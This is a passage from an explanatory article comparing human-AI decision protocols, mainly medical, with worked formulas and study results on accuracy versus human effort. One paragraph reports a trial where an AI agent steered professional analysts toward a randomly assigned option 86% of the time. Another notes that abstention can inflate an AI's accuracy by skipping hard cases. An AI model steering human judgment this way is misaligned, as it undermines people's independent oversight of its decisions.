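# Deferral, abstention and repeated judgment in human-AI decisions: accuracy gained and efficiency lost

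## What an extra judgment buys and what it costs

In human-AI decision making, people and AI systems both contribute to a decision on the same case, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a video is fake. Most often the AI acts as an advisor, offering a prediction that a person can follow or ignore when making the final decision. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of over 100 papers, reports that safety, ethical and legal concerns often rule out full automation in areas like medicine and criminal justice, while people working without AI can be slow and inaccurate.

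Besides using an advisor, an organisation can ask a person and an AI separately and compare their answers, let the AI decide only the cases where its confidence is high, or pay for a second human opinion on every case. These arrangements differ in how many errors they leave and how much human time they use.

### Two readings of one scan

Northwell Health, a US hospital system, tested an AI tool made by Aidoc on 3,856 CT angiograms, scans of the brain's blood vessels. Radiologists and the AI checked the scans in parallel for aneurysms, weak spots in an artery wall that can bulge and burst, and the radiologists did not see the AI's results. According to Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026), the two agreed on more than 96% of the scans, and the AI found 55 aneurysms that the radiologists had not reported. The AI found 84.6% of the aneurysms, against 71.8% for the radiologists.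 But when radiologists reported an aneurysm, they were right 92.7% of the time, against 78.2% for the AI.

In *AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection* (O'Sullivan, 2026), the radiologists found 30 aneurysms that the AI missed. The AI reported 101 findings that the radiologists did not, and 46 of those were false alarms.

In each of those 101 scans, the radiologist saw nothing wrong and the AI reported an aneurysm. A hospital that always believed the AI in these cases would be wrong 46 times, and one that always believed the radiologist would be wrong 55 times. The obvious remedy is to have another radiologist look, but that takes up more of the radiologists' time.

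The extra time depends on which scans get a second look. The published percentages imply that the radiologists and the AI disagreed on roughly 140 scans, so rereading only those would take about 140 extra readings, compared with 3,856 if a second radiologist read every scan. But rereading only the disagreements would not find an aneurysm that both the radiologist and the AI missed. Such aneurysms are also missing from the study's count, since the percentages imply a total of about 195, the same as the number found by the radiologists, the AI or both.

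### The vocabulary

A *decision protocol* is a fixed rule that says who judges a case, in what order, and how their judgments determine the final decision. For example, a radiologist and an AI both read every scan, and a second radiologist decides when they disagree. A *query* is a request for a judgment on one case, made to a human unless the text says otherwise. *Queries per case* is the average number of human judgments a protocol uses to settle one case. A protocol that needs fewer queries per case is more *efficient*.

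Judgments are *independent* when the judges make them without seeing one another's, as in the Northwell readings. Independent judges can still make the same mistakes. For example, two radiologists in separate rooms can overlook the same tiny aneurysm. *Error correlation* is the tendency of two judges to be wrong on the same cases.

Hospitals often don't keep the two judgments independent, which makes agreement between them hard to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied a hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists and AI agreed on 96.7% of scans; the AI alone reported a clot on 1.7%, and the radiologist alone on 1.6%. These figures are similar to Northwell's, but these radiologists could see the AI's alerts before they signed their reports. They rejected 30% of the clots that the AI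 flagged in the first year, and only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have got used to going along with it; it is unclear from the data which. Either way, some of the 96.7% agreement may come from radiologists following the AI rather than reaching the same conclusion independently.

*Abstention* means that the AI gives no answer on a case. In the simplest version, the AI answers only when its confidence is above a cutoff. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) also describes systems that learn one function to predict and, together with it, another to decide whether to withhold the prediction, so abstention need not follow a simple cutoff. *Deferral* means that the AI abstains and passes the case to another judge, who decides it. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the AI decides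 itself.

In *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026), one version of the AI classified 735 of 811 patients, a coverage of about 91%, and left the other 76 for someone else. Abstention helped somewhat, since the AI deferred about 17% of the cancers and only 6% of the benign cases. But the AI still made 64 errors on the patients it classified, and 46 of those were cancers that it confidently called benign.

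### Every case, or only some

An organisation can use extra human judgments in two broad ways. It can ask several judges about every case and combine their answers, or it can settle most cases on the first judgment and send only the rest for further review.

Reviewing a selection of cases is efficient only if the selection is good. *Evaluation of AI-Powered Routine Screening of Clinically Acquired cMRIs* describes an AI that searched 907 routine brain scans for aneurysms and flagged 161 of them, or 17.8%. Human readers judged that between 2.3% and 6.5% of the scans contained an aneurysm, depending on how unclear cases are counted. They dismissed 67.6% of the AI's individual findings as irrelevant. Rereading 161 scans is still far less work than rereading 907, but most of that work would go into dismissing false alarms. At Northwell, by contrast, more than half of the findings that only the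 AI reported were real.

Asking several judges about every case avoids having to select which cases need extra judgments, and the number of queries it needs is easy to calculate. If a human is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no cases, asking once about each of 1,000 cases takes 1,000 queries and leaves 200 errors.

Now let three such humans vote. The third needs to judge a case only if the first two disagree, because two matching votes already make a majority. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, derive the accuracy and the cost of this protocol for humans who are each right with probability p and whose errors are uncorrelated:

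accuracy = p² + 2p²(1 − p)

queries per case = 3 − [p² + (1 − p)²]

In the first formula, p² is the chance that the first two humans are both right. The other term is the chance that only one of them is right and the third agrees with that one. It has a factor of 2 because either of the first two could be the one who is wrong. In the second formula, the square bracket is the chance that the first two agree, rightly or wrongly, so that no third query is needed.

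With p = 0.8, the first two humans agree on 680 of the 1,000 cases. They are both right on 640 and both wrong on 40. The remaining 320 go to the third human, who gets 256 right and 64 wrong. That makes 896 correct decisions, or 89.6%, and 104 errors. The protocol uses 2,320 queries, or 2.32 per case. Compared with a single human, it avoids 96 errors and uses 1,320 more queries, or about 14 per error avoided.

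All 96 extra correct decisions come from the third human's answers on the 320 cases where the first two humans disagree. The second human alone adds nothing to accuracy. The first and second humans are each right on 160 of the split cases, so always keeping either one's answer would still give 800 correct decisions. The second round of 1,000 queries identifies the 320 cases that deserve another look, and the third human then gets 256 of them right instead of 160. Once those cases are identified, each avoided error takes only about 3 more queries. Most of the extra queries go to finding the doubtful cases, so a method that found the same cases with fewer queries would greatly reduce the number needed per avoided error.

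The price also depends on how good the humans are. The same formulas give these results for 1,000 cases:

| Accuracy of each human | Errors, one human | Errors, three-human vote | Queries, three-human vote | Extra queries per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 352 | 2,480 | 31 |
| 70% | 300 | 216 | 2,420 | 17 |
| 80% | 200 | 104 | 2,320 | 14 |
| 90% | 100 | 28 | 2,180 | 16 |
| 95% | 50 | 7 | 2,095 | 26 |

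Extra votes from weak judges add little accuracy, because two wrong votes often outvote a right one. Very good judges leave few errors to correct, but the protocol still requires a second reading of all 1,000 cases. If each judge is right less than half the time, voting lowers accuracy. For example, the majority vote of three humans who are each right 40% of the time is right only about 35% of the time.

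All of these figures assume uncorrelated errors. If the three humans always erred on the same 200 cases, the first two would never disagree, so the third would never get a query, and the protocol would use 2,000 queries and still leave 200 errors. Real groups tend to fall between these extremes because, as Berger and colleagues point out, people who decide separately still tend to rely on similar information and process it in similar ways. So 14 queries per avoided error is closer to a best case than to what we should expect in practice.

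### Why one number cannot choose the protocol

The three-human vote makes about half as many errors as the single human but uses more than twice as many queries. Someone who considered only accuracy would choose the vote and keep adding judges as long as each one removed another error, however many queries that took, while someone who considered only the number of queries would ask no humans at all. A protocol is clearly better if it makes fewer errors and also uses fewer queries. Otherwise, somebody has to decide how many queries an avoided error is worth, and every score that combines errors and queries includes that decision, explicitly or implicitly.

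Abstention makes accuracy even harder to interpret, because an AI can raise its score by skipping difficult cases. In *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026), a model scored 0.825 on all cases, on a measure that averages performance over the possible answers. Its score rose to about 0.863 when the 10% of cases it was least confident about were removed. The paper rightly warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. They cover different sets of cases, and somebody would still have to decide the ones that were removed.

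The deferral rate has the opposite fault. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, points out that this rate cannot show whether a deployment is acceptable, because it leaves out what happens to the deferred cases. If doctors were right about 95% of the 76 ultrasound patients the AI deferred, they would add about 4 errors to the AI's 64. If they were right about 80%, they would add about 15. Coverage would be the same either way. We can't safely assume the higher figure, because the cases that an AI finds difficult may be difficult for doctors too.

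A second version of the ultrasound AI passed 13 fewer patients to doctors than the first but made 6 more errors on the patients it kept (70 errors on 748 patients, compared with 64 on 735). Whether that is a good trade also depends on how the doctors would do with the patients each version passes on, and on what else they could do with the time. The types of error matter too, because a missed cancer and a false alarm each count as one error but do very different amounts of harm. The second version missed 53 cancers among the patients it kept, and the first missed 46.

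The effort needed to avoid an error varies by setting, even when the protocol and the AI stay the same. O'Sullivan reports that among Northwell's hospital inpatients, the AI found 18 additional aneurysms and raised 7 false alarms. Among outpatients, it found only 4, with more false alarms than real findings. Checking every alert would therefore be a good use of a radiologist's time for inpatients, but less so for outpatients.

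There are four main views on how to organise human-AI decisions. The first is that a human and an AI should judge every case independently, with a second human breaking ties. The second is that slower protocols, with more steps or more judges, can be worth the extra time, and that the right one depends on the setting. The third, which gives priority to saving human time, is that the AI should decide the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to people. The fourth is that if either the human or the AI is clearly more accurate, there is a case for letting that judge decide alone.

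## The case for independent judgments with a tie-break

Berger and colleagues defend a protocol in which one human and the AI judge every case separately, and a second human judges only the cases on which they disagree. The main idea is that an AI can replace the second voter in a three-human vote, whose only role is to show which cases are in dispute. This takes one fewer query per case.

Andersen, Analytis and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation trees*, proposed the protocol and tried it on skin lesions, where it did better than either the human experts or the algorithm alone. It has three steps:

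1. A human and the AI each judge the case, and the human does not see the AI's answer.
2. If the two answers match, that answer is final.
3. If they differ, a second human judges the case, and the second human's answer is final.

Each final answer is therefore one that at least one person reached without the AI's help. Berger and colleagues emphasize this because laws such as the EU's AI Act call for human oversight of high-stakes decisions.

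### Accuracy and cost

Let h be the accuracy of each human and m the accuracy of the AI, and suppose for now that their errors are uncorrelated. The final decision is right if the first human and the AI are both right (probability hm), if the first human is right, the AI wrong and the second human right (h(1 − m)h), or if the first human is wrong and the other two are right ((1 − h)mh). Adding these up gives

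accuracy = hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh

The first human uses one query on every case. The second uses one only when the first human and the AI disagree, so

queries per case = 2 − [hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)]

where the square bracket is again the chance that they agree.

If each human is right 80% of the time (h = 0.80) and the AI 85% (m = 0.85), the first human and the AI agree on 710 of 1,000 cases and are both wrong on 30 of those. In the other 290, the AI is right 170 times and the first human 120 times. A second human decides these disputes and gets 232 right, which brings the total to 912 correct decisions, or 91.2%, at 1.29 human queries per case. A vote among three equally accurate humans is right 89.6% of the time and uses 2.32 queries per case. Compared with a single human, the tie-break protocol uses about 2.6 extra queries per error avoided (290 queries for 112 errors), and the vote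 uses about 14.

The accuracy formula simplifies to h² + 2h(1 − h)m. Putting h in place of m gives the formula for the three-human vote. So the tie-break protocol is more accurate than the vote exactly when the AI is more accurate than one of the humans. It beats a single human whenever the AI is right more than half the time, though a weak AI makes this an expensive way to avoid errors. For humans who are right 80% of the time:

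| Accuracy of the AI | Errors per 1,000 cases | Queries | Extra queries per error avoided, compared with one human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 168 | 1,440 | 14 |
| 70% | 136 | 1,380 | 6 |
| 80% | 104 | 1,320 | 3 |
| 85% | 88 | 1,290 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 72 | 1,260 | 2 |

When the AI is 60% accurate, the first human is already right in 320 of the 440 disputes, so the second human spends most of their time reviewing judgments that needed no correction.

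The two humans need not be equally accurate. In the example with an AI that is 85% accurate, raising either human's accuracy by one percentage point raises the whole protocol's accuracy by 0.29 points. But the first human judges 1,000 cases and the tie-breaker only 290, so a scarce expert is better used as the tie-breaker.

### When people and the AI make the same mistakes

These figures are too good because real judges' errors are correlated. Berger and colleagues model this by treating the first human as a leader. Each of the other judges copies the leader's answer with some probability and otherwise judges alone. The copying is only a device for producing correlated answers. They measure the resulting agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance given their accuracies, and 1 when they always agree.

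Suppose kappa is 0.5 between two humans and 0.25 between a human and the AI, with accuracies of 80% and 85% as before. The tie-break protocol then gets 84.5% of cases right at 1.22 queries per case, slightly below the AI alone. The three-human vote gets 82.4% right at 2.16 queries. Both lose most of their advantage over a single human, but the vote loses more because all its judges are human and tend to make the same mistakes. The number of cases that the first human and the AI both get wrong rises from 30 to 66 per 1,000, and the second human never sees these cases.

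The argument for using an AI as the second judge therefore depends partly on its making different mistakes from people, and there is decent evidence that it often does. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* gives this as the reason why doctors and AI models together were the most accurate in a study by a Max Planck Institute team. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, humans resembled other humans more than they resembled the AI in five of six datasets. The exception was predicting whether a defendant would be rearrested, where human–AI kappa was slightly higher than human–human kappa (by 0.034).

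### The test on six datasets

To test the protocol, Berger and colleagues used six published collections of cases that people had already judged without AI. Three included an AI's answers, and the researchers trained their own model for the other three. For each case, they formed every ordered pair of humans, placed the AI's answer between the two human judgments, and worked out what decision the protocol would have produced and how many humans it would have needed. They did the same for three-human votes, using up to 25,000 combinations of people per case.

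| Task | Cases | Humans | Accuracy gain over three-human vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, images taken with a dermoscope | 100 | 157 | 10.4 |
| Melanoma, images from other cameras | 100 | 145 | 8.5 |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | 7.9 |
| Criminal rearrest | 1,000 | 400 | 2.3 |
| Geopolitical forecasts, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 | 10.4 |
| Geopolitical forecasts, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | 4.5 |

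The protocol also used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than the three-person vote. It was more accurate than a majority vote of 15 people in all six datasets, so the small number of voters does not fully explain the three-person vote's lower accuracy.

The rearrest result is a useful check on the theory. The model used only two facts, the defendant's age and number of prior crimes, and was only slightly more accurate than the humans. The formula predicts a small gain in that situation, and the gain was the smallest of the six. The saving in human judgments was the largest, at 44%, so even a simple model that is only slightly more accurate than humans can replace the second voter.

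For each dataset, the researchers chose the AI setting at which the protocol was most accurate, which could have exaggerated its advantage. But the differences persisted when they chose the setting using four fifths of the cases and tested it on the rest, repeating this 1,000 times. Accuracy is also a poor measure for the melanoma images, because only 20 of the 100 lesions in each set were malignant, so a judge who called everything benign would score 80%. In every dataset, however, there was at least one setting at which the protocol found more of the positive cases than the three-human vote and raised fewer false alarms, so its advantage does not come just from favouring the more common answer.

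### Choosing which errors to make

That setting is the AI's threshold. The AI gives a probability, such as a 30% chance that a lesion is malignant, and someone has to decide how high the probability must be to count as a yes. The threshold can be changed in a moment, unlike a human's caution, which is hard to adjust.

If the threshold is so high that the AI's answer is always no, the protocol classifies a lesion as malignant only when both humans answer yes. When the first human answers no, the AI agrees and the case is closed. When the first human answers yes, the AI disagrees and the second human has to confirm. The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz used the term *hierarchy* for an organisation in which a proposal needs everyone's approval. If the threshold is so low that the AI's answer is always yes, one human yes is enough, an arrangement they called a *polyarchy*.

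Suppose each human finds 80% of melanomas and wrongly flags 20% of benign lesions, with uncorrelated errors. The hierarchy finds 64% of the melanomas and flags 4% of the benign lesions, while the polyarchy finds 96% and flags 36%. With an AI that finds 85% of the melanomas and flags 15% of the benign lesions, the protocol finds 91.2% and flags 8.8%. If the AI's threshold is lowered so that it finds 95% and flags 40%, the protocol finds 94.4% and flags 16.8%. At this lower threshold, the protocol's detection rate is 1.6 percentage points below the polyarchy's, and it raises less than half as many false alarms.

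The threshold also changes the amount of human work. In 1,000 lesions, of which 200 are malignant, each human says yes 320 times. A second human is therefore needed 320 times in the hierarchy and 680 times in the polyarchy. An organisation that is very keen to avoid missing cancers will need a second reading of nearly every healthy patient, unless its AI is good at ruling cases out.

### Against the AI as advisor

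Without this protocol, most organisations would use the AI as an advisor, and few would hold a three-human vote. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates automatically, finds that people working with AI do better than people alone by about half a standard deviation, averaged over 1,955 results. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone, by about a third of a standard deviation.

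In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested whether keeping human and AI judgments separate would be more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. They used ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, some made with the advice and some without. They simulated the tie-break protocol using the unaided judgments and compared it with the decisions people made with advice. The protocol was more accurate in all ten datasets, with a pooled gain of 4.45 percentage points.

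The pooled figure depends heavily on the rearrest dataset, which supplies 1,983 of the 3,220 cases and showed an above-average gain. The unweighted average of the ten gains is about 3.4 points. In four of the datasets (headlines, beer reviews, non-expert colonoscopy and the smaller skin cancer dataset), the uncertainty range for the gain includes zero.

The comparison also isn't between equally costly protocols. An advised human uses one query per case, while the tie-break protocol needed a second human in 20% to 49% of cases. Dividing the extra queries by the errors avoided gives a rough price for each dataset:

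| Task | Gain over advised humans (percentage points) | Queries per case | Extra queries per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 6.7 | 1.49 | 7 |
| Criminal rearrest | 5.8 | 1.38 | 7 |
| Skin cancer, 24 cases | 4.7 | 1.35 | 7 |
| Deepfake videos | 4.6 | 1.42 | 9 |
| Skin cancer, 196 cases | 3.3 | 1.33 | 10 |
| News headlines | 3.0 | 1.48 | 16 |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 2.2 | 1.20 | 9 |
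| Tone of book reviews | 2.2 | 1.22 | 10 |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 1.1 | 1.25 | 22 |
| Tone of beer reviews | 0.3 | 1.30 | about 110 |

For most of these tasks, an organisation that already uses an AI advisor would need 7 to 10 extra human judgments for each error it avoided by switching. This is much higher than the 2.6 in the worked example because the comparison is now with an advised human, who already does better than an unaided one, and because real errors are correlated. Whether the extra judgments are worthwhile depends on how serious an error is, and for beer reviews they plainly aren't.

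Less skilled people gained the most. In the five datasets where the same people judged with and without advice, Berger and colleagues sorted them into thirds by their unaided accuracy. The protocol beat advice by 8 points when the first human came from the weakest third, and by 1.9 points when the first human came from the strongest. The weakest group's gain rose to 17 points with a strong tie-breaker, but all three groups would have done slightly better with AI advice if the tie-breaker was weak. This supports the suggestion that junior staff should judge first and senior staff should settle disputes.

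### Why advice loses information

Advice and tie-breaking can lead to different decisions only when the first human and the AI disagree, which happened in about a third of cases. In 21% of all cases the AI was right and the human wrong, and in 13% it was the other way round.

When the AI was right, tie-breakers agreed with it 71% of the time, although they had not seen its answer. Advised humans gave up their own wrong answer only 34% of the time. Advised humans did better when the AI was wrong, rejecting its answer 80% of the time, compared with 47% for tie-breakers.

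Per 1,000 cases, tie-breakers accept about 78 more correct AI answers than advised humans do, and about 43 more wrong ones. That is a net gain of 35 correct decisions, or 3.5 percentage points, which is close to the simple average of the gains. If those percentages held elsewhere, the tie-break protocol would produce more correct decisions whenever the AI was right in more than about 47% of its disagreements with the human. In these datasets it was right in about 62%. If the AI were clearly worse than the people using it, advised humans would be the better choice because they are more reluctant to adopt its answers.

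Tie-breakers were right on 47% of these cases, slightly worse than a coin flip. If errors were uncorrelated, they would have been as accurate on these cases as on any others. When an AI gets a case wrong, people often do too, so a first human who gets such a case right is likely to be outvoted.

Berger and colleagues describe the advised human with a model from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. Here the signal is a correct AI answer. The hit rate (HR) is how often people adopt a correct AI answer that contradicts their own, and the false alarm rate (FAR) is how often they adopt a wrong one. The accuracy of an advised human is then

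hm + h(1 − m)(1 − FAR) + (1 − h)m × HR

The model uses the two rates, HR and FAR, to calculate two traits. Discrimination, d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR), where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, measures how well people tell good advice from bad. Bias, c = −½[z(HR) + z(FAR)], measures how reluctant they are to take any advice. The model correctly predicted which approach would win in 37 of 41 comparisons. Berger and colleagues conclude that people given advice are too poor at telling good advice from bad and take too little advice.

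The pooled percentages suggest that the second problem is much bigger. Putting them into the formulas gives advised humans a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of 0.63. If we treat siding with the AI as taking its advice, tie-breakers have a d′ of 0.48 and a c of −0.31. So tie-breakers were hardly better at separating right AI answers from wrong ones, but they sided with the AI far more often. If advised humans kept their own d′ but had the tie-breakers' c, they would get about 207 of the 340 disputed cases right, compared with 175 for the actual advised humans and 210 for the tie-breakers. This calculation is rough because it averages over very different tasks, but it suggests that much of the gain might be available without a second human if people could learn to take more advice.

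### Could better advice close the gap?

Other evidence also supports the view that people underuse AI. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, studied 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. Participants gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. In a simulation, correcting this added about 2.6 points of accuracy with the stronger model, GPT-4o, and almost nothing with the weaker one. Kong and colleagues also point out that an advised person may count the same evidence twice, by treating the AI's answer as new support when it rests on facts the person already had. Shared evidence is also a problem for the tie-break protocol, which accepts agreement between the human and the AI as final even if both relied on the same misleading clue.

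Feedback may help too. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 experiments on human–AI combinations and found that only 10 had told participants whether their answers were right. Combinations tended to do better in those 10, though the evidence is tentative and no experiment had varied feedback directly. In two of the ten advice datasets, the beer and book reviews, people got feedback after every answer, and the tie-break protocol's advantage was small. Those people were also already good at the task, so feedback may not be the reason the advantage was small.

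People who are encouraged to take more advice can easily take too much. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, gave people hard questions on which the AI's advice was always wrong. With the AI available, participants were right about a third as often as without it, and nearly twice as confident. In a trial described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked with an AI agent that favoured a randomly assigned option, and they chose that option 86% of the time. The decisions could have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, but human judgment is a weak check on an AI that can steer it this easily.

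People resist advice in some settings and accept it uncritically in others, and an organisation can't easily know in advance which will happen. I think this is the best argument for separate judgments.

A tie-breaker who hasn't seen the AI's answer can't defer to it or resist it, so the protocol's accuracy depends on how well people do the task itself.

### Where the evidence is weaker

That dependence is a weakness when people are bad at the task. Four of the ten datasets included a total of 16 conditions in which the AI explained its answers. The tie-break protocol was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of them, about equal in 2 and worse in 3. All three of the worse results came from the fake hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people were right 51% of the time, about as often as chance. People who saw the AI's answer along with a statement of its accuracy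 beat the protocol by 6 points because they had a reason to follow the AI.

The count of 11 wins is also a little high, because three of them came from conditions in which people saw highlighted words or similar examples but never the AI's answer. Excluding those conditions, the protocol won 8 of 13.

The protocol is more promising with skilled people. Berger, Andersen and colleagues (2024) tested it on deepfakes, rearrest and skin tumours in *In search for complementarity*, and found that with high-performing humans it could beat both the human-only version and the algorithm. These people tended to disagree with the algorithm on the right cases.

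The larger uncertainty is that both 2026 studies simulated the protocol from judgments people had already made, so no tie-breaker knew that a case was in dispute. A real tie-breaker would know, because they would be asked only when there was a dispute, and would face a steady run of difficult cases. A doctor in that position might look harder, try to guess which answer came from the AI, or take longer over each case, in which case the number of queries would understate the time required. Simulations cannot show which of these happens, so clinical tests of the same protocol are stronger evidence on this point.

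## The case for slower protocols chosen to fit the setting

In *Five Degrees of Separation*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025) compared the tie-break protocol with other arrangements on doctors' diagnoses, and it came first in three studies out of four. They still argue that no protocol is best everywhere and that accuracy on today's cases is only one thing to consider. A protocol that makes people work out their own answers takes more time, but it may keep them attentive and stop their skills from fading.

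They compare five protocols, with names that mostly come from James Pierce's work on how design can limit people's use of technology:

| Protocol | Name in the paper | What happens | Human judgments for n cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | Foreclosure | One person decides without any AI | n |
| AI-first | Traditional | One person sees the AI's answer together with the case, then decides | n |
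| Human-first | Inhibition | One person records an answer, then sees the AI's answer and makes a final decision | 2n |
| Tie-break | Displacement | One person and the AI judge separately, and a second person decides if they disagree | n + (1 − agreement rate)n |
| AI alone | Replacement | The AI decides | 0 |

AI-first and human-first are both forms of AI as advisor, and differ only in whether the person has to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. The count of 2n for human-first probably overstates the work, since looking again at a scan you have just read should take less time than reading a new one.

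### Four clinical studies

The doctors in these studies judged past cases in online questionnaires. They looked for knee lesions on MRI scans and spinal fractures on X-rays, classified heartbeat patterns on ECGs, and assessed bleeding and inflammation in short endoscopy videos. The MRI and ECG studies used a simulated AI with a fixed accuracy.

| | Knee MRI | ECG | Spinal X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
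| Participants | 14 | 44 | 16 | 256 |
| Cases | 240 | 20 | 18 | up to 90 |
| Human alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI-first | 84% | 82% | no result | no result |
| Human-first | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Tie-break | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |

The X-ray and endoscopy studies did not test the AI-first protocol, so in two of the three cases where the tie-break protocol did best, it was not compared with its most common alternative. No doctor acted as a tie-breaker. The researchers instead simulated the protocol by drawing participants' first answers at random, much as Berger and colleagues did, so the results have the same weakness.

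The published margins of error for the tie-break results are one percentage point or less, but they depend on the number of random draws, not the number of doctors or cases. With only 18 X-rays, each image accounts for more than 5 points, so the gap between 89% and 88% on X-rays is very weak evidence of a real difference.

In the MRI study, humans were right 76% of the time and the AI 80%. The formula for uncorrelated errors predicts that the tie-break protocol will be right 87% of the time, which matches the observed figure. In the ECG study, with humans at 54% and the AI at 70%, it predicts 64%, and the observed figure was 63%. The formula therefore correctly predicts that the protocol will be less accurate than the AI alone in the ECG study. The protocol was also far less accurate there than readers who saw the AI's answer at once, who were right 82% of the time.

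At those accuracies, the first reader and the AI would disagree on 484 of 1,000 ECGs, and the AI would be right on 322 of these. A second reader who is right 54% of the time would get only 261 of the 484 right, so asking that reader is worse than accepting the AI's answer in every disagreement. With readers this weak, tie-breaking improves on the AI alone only if the AI's overall accuracy is below about 58%. For readers as good as those in the MRI study, the limit is about 91%.

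The AI-first readers did much better than either unaided readers or the AI, so they must have caught some of the AI's mistakes. It may be easier to check a suggested reading of an ECG than to come up with one. The result needs repeating, because an AI that is right on 70% of 20 ECGs is wrong on only six. But it is a clear counterexample to any rule that people and AI should always judge separately. It also fits Berger and colleagues' data on fake hotel reviews, where advice again worked best and unaided people were much less accurate than the AI.

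### What the extra judgments bought

Compared with one human alone, the tie-break protocol used 3 to about 4 extra human judgments per error avoided in all four studies. The human-first protocol used about 8 on ECGs, 11 on X-rays, 33 on endoscopy videos and 100 on MRI scans. The AI-first protocol used no extra judgments, and on ECGs it was both more accurate and more efficient than the tie-break protocol. On MRI scans, a hospital that switched from AI-first to tie-breaking would need about 11 extra judgments for each error it avoided.

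The human-first protocol did poorly in these figures. It uses the most human judgments of the five protocols, but it beat the AI alone only on X-rays. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, hounds and white boxes*, had already reported that AI-first was more accurate than human-first in experiments on knee MRI and ECG.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, examined why human-first protocols so often disappoint. They analysed seven datasets, several of which seem to come from the same four studies, and found complementarity in only three. Their explanation starts with protocols in which any decision the human and the AI agree on is final. The combination then differs from the AI alone only in disagreements decided in the human's favour, so it beats the AI only if the human is right in more than half of them. Likewise,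 it beats the human alone only if the AI is right in more than half of the disagreements decided in the AI's favour.

The second condition held in all seven datasets. The first failed in the four datasets without complementarity, and in all four the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes people rely on it too much and stop correcting it.

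In their own counts, the clinicians look much more stubborn than over-reliant. Across those four datasets, the clinicians' first answers differed from the AI's 3,204 times, and they kept their own answer in 74% of those cases. They were right only 43% of the time when they kept their answer, and 80% of the time when they switched to the AI's. Asking people to commit to an answer first may well encourage this stubbornness. The X-ray readers, who gained 9 points from the protocol, switched in 44% of disagreements and were right most of the time when they didn't.

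### Choosing a protocol from three numbers

If the best protocol depends on the setting, a hospital needs a way to choose one. Cabitza and colleagues offer a selection chart, or "choice nomogram", with three inputs: the accuracy of unaided people (h), the accuracy of the AI (m), and appropriate reliance (R). Appropriate reliance is roughly how often people accept the AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. When a person already agreed with the AI, the case counts only if the advice changed their confidence in the appropriate direction.

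The chart recommends the protocol with the highest estimated accuracy. For human alone and AI alone the estimates are simply h and m, and for tie-breaking the chart uses the formula for uncorrelated errors. The other two are

AI-first = the larger of R and m

human-first = hm + [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)m] × R

In the human-first formula, hm is the chance that the person and the AI are both initially right. The term in square brackets is the chance that exactly one of them is right, and R is the chance that the person picks the right answer in that case.

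The chart picked the most accurate of the tested protocols in all four studies. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the inputs came from the same experiments as the results. The human-first formula is also poor at predicting the actual accuracy:

| | Knee MRI | ECG | Spinal X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reliance | 27% | 84% | 45% | 51% |
| Human-first, predicted | 70% | 78% | 77% | 80% |
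| Human-first, observed | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |

On ECGs the formula puts human-first 8 points above the AI alone, when it was actually 4 points below.

A more basic problem is that the AI-first formula assumes people who see the AI's answer never do worse than the AI, although in the *AutoAnalysis* figures, combinations of people and AI usually do worse than the better of the two. Because of this assumption, AI alone can never rank above AI-first on the chart, however good the AI is and however badly people use it.

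The chart is more useful for deciding whether the tie-break protocol is worth trying. That decision requires only the accuracy of the people and of the AI, and a hospital can measure both without having them interact. The chart also shows how accurate the AI has to be. If doctors are right 85% of the time and the hospital wants 90%, an AI that is right about 70% of the time is enough, provided errors are uncorrelated.

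Other researchers also want hospitals to fit the workflow to the setting. In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, published by the Radiological Society of North America, Dr. Rajpurkar argues that radiologists are "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it". He recommends clearly separating the roles of AI and radiologists, and expects frontline radiologists to adapt those roles to their own needs.

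### Nine rules for combining readers

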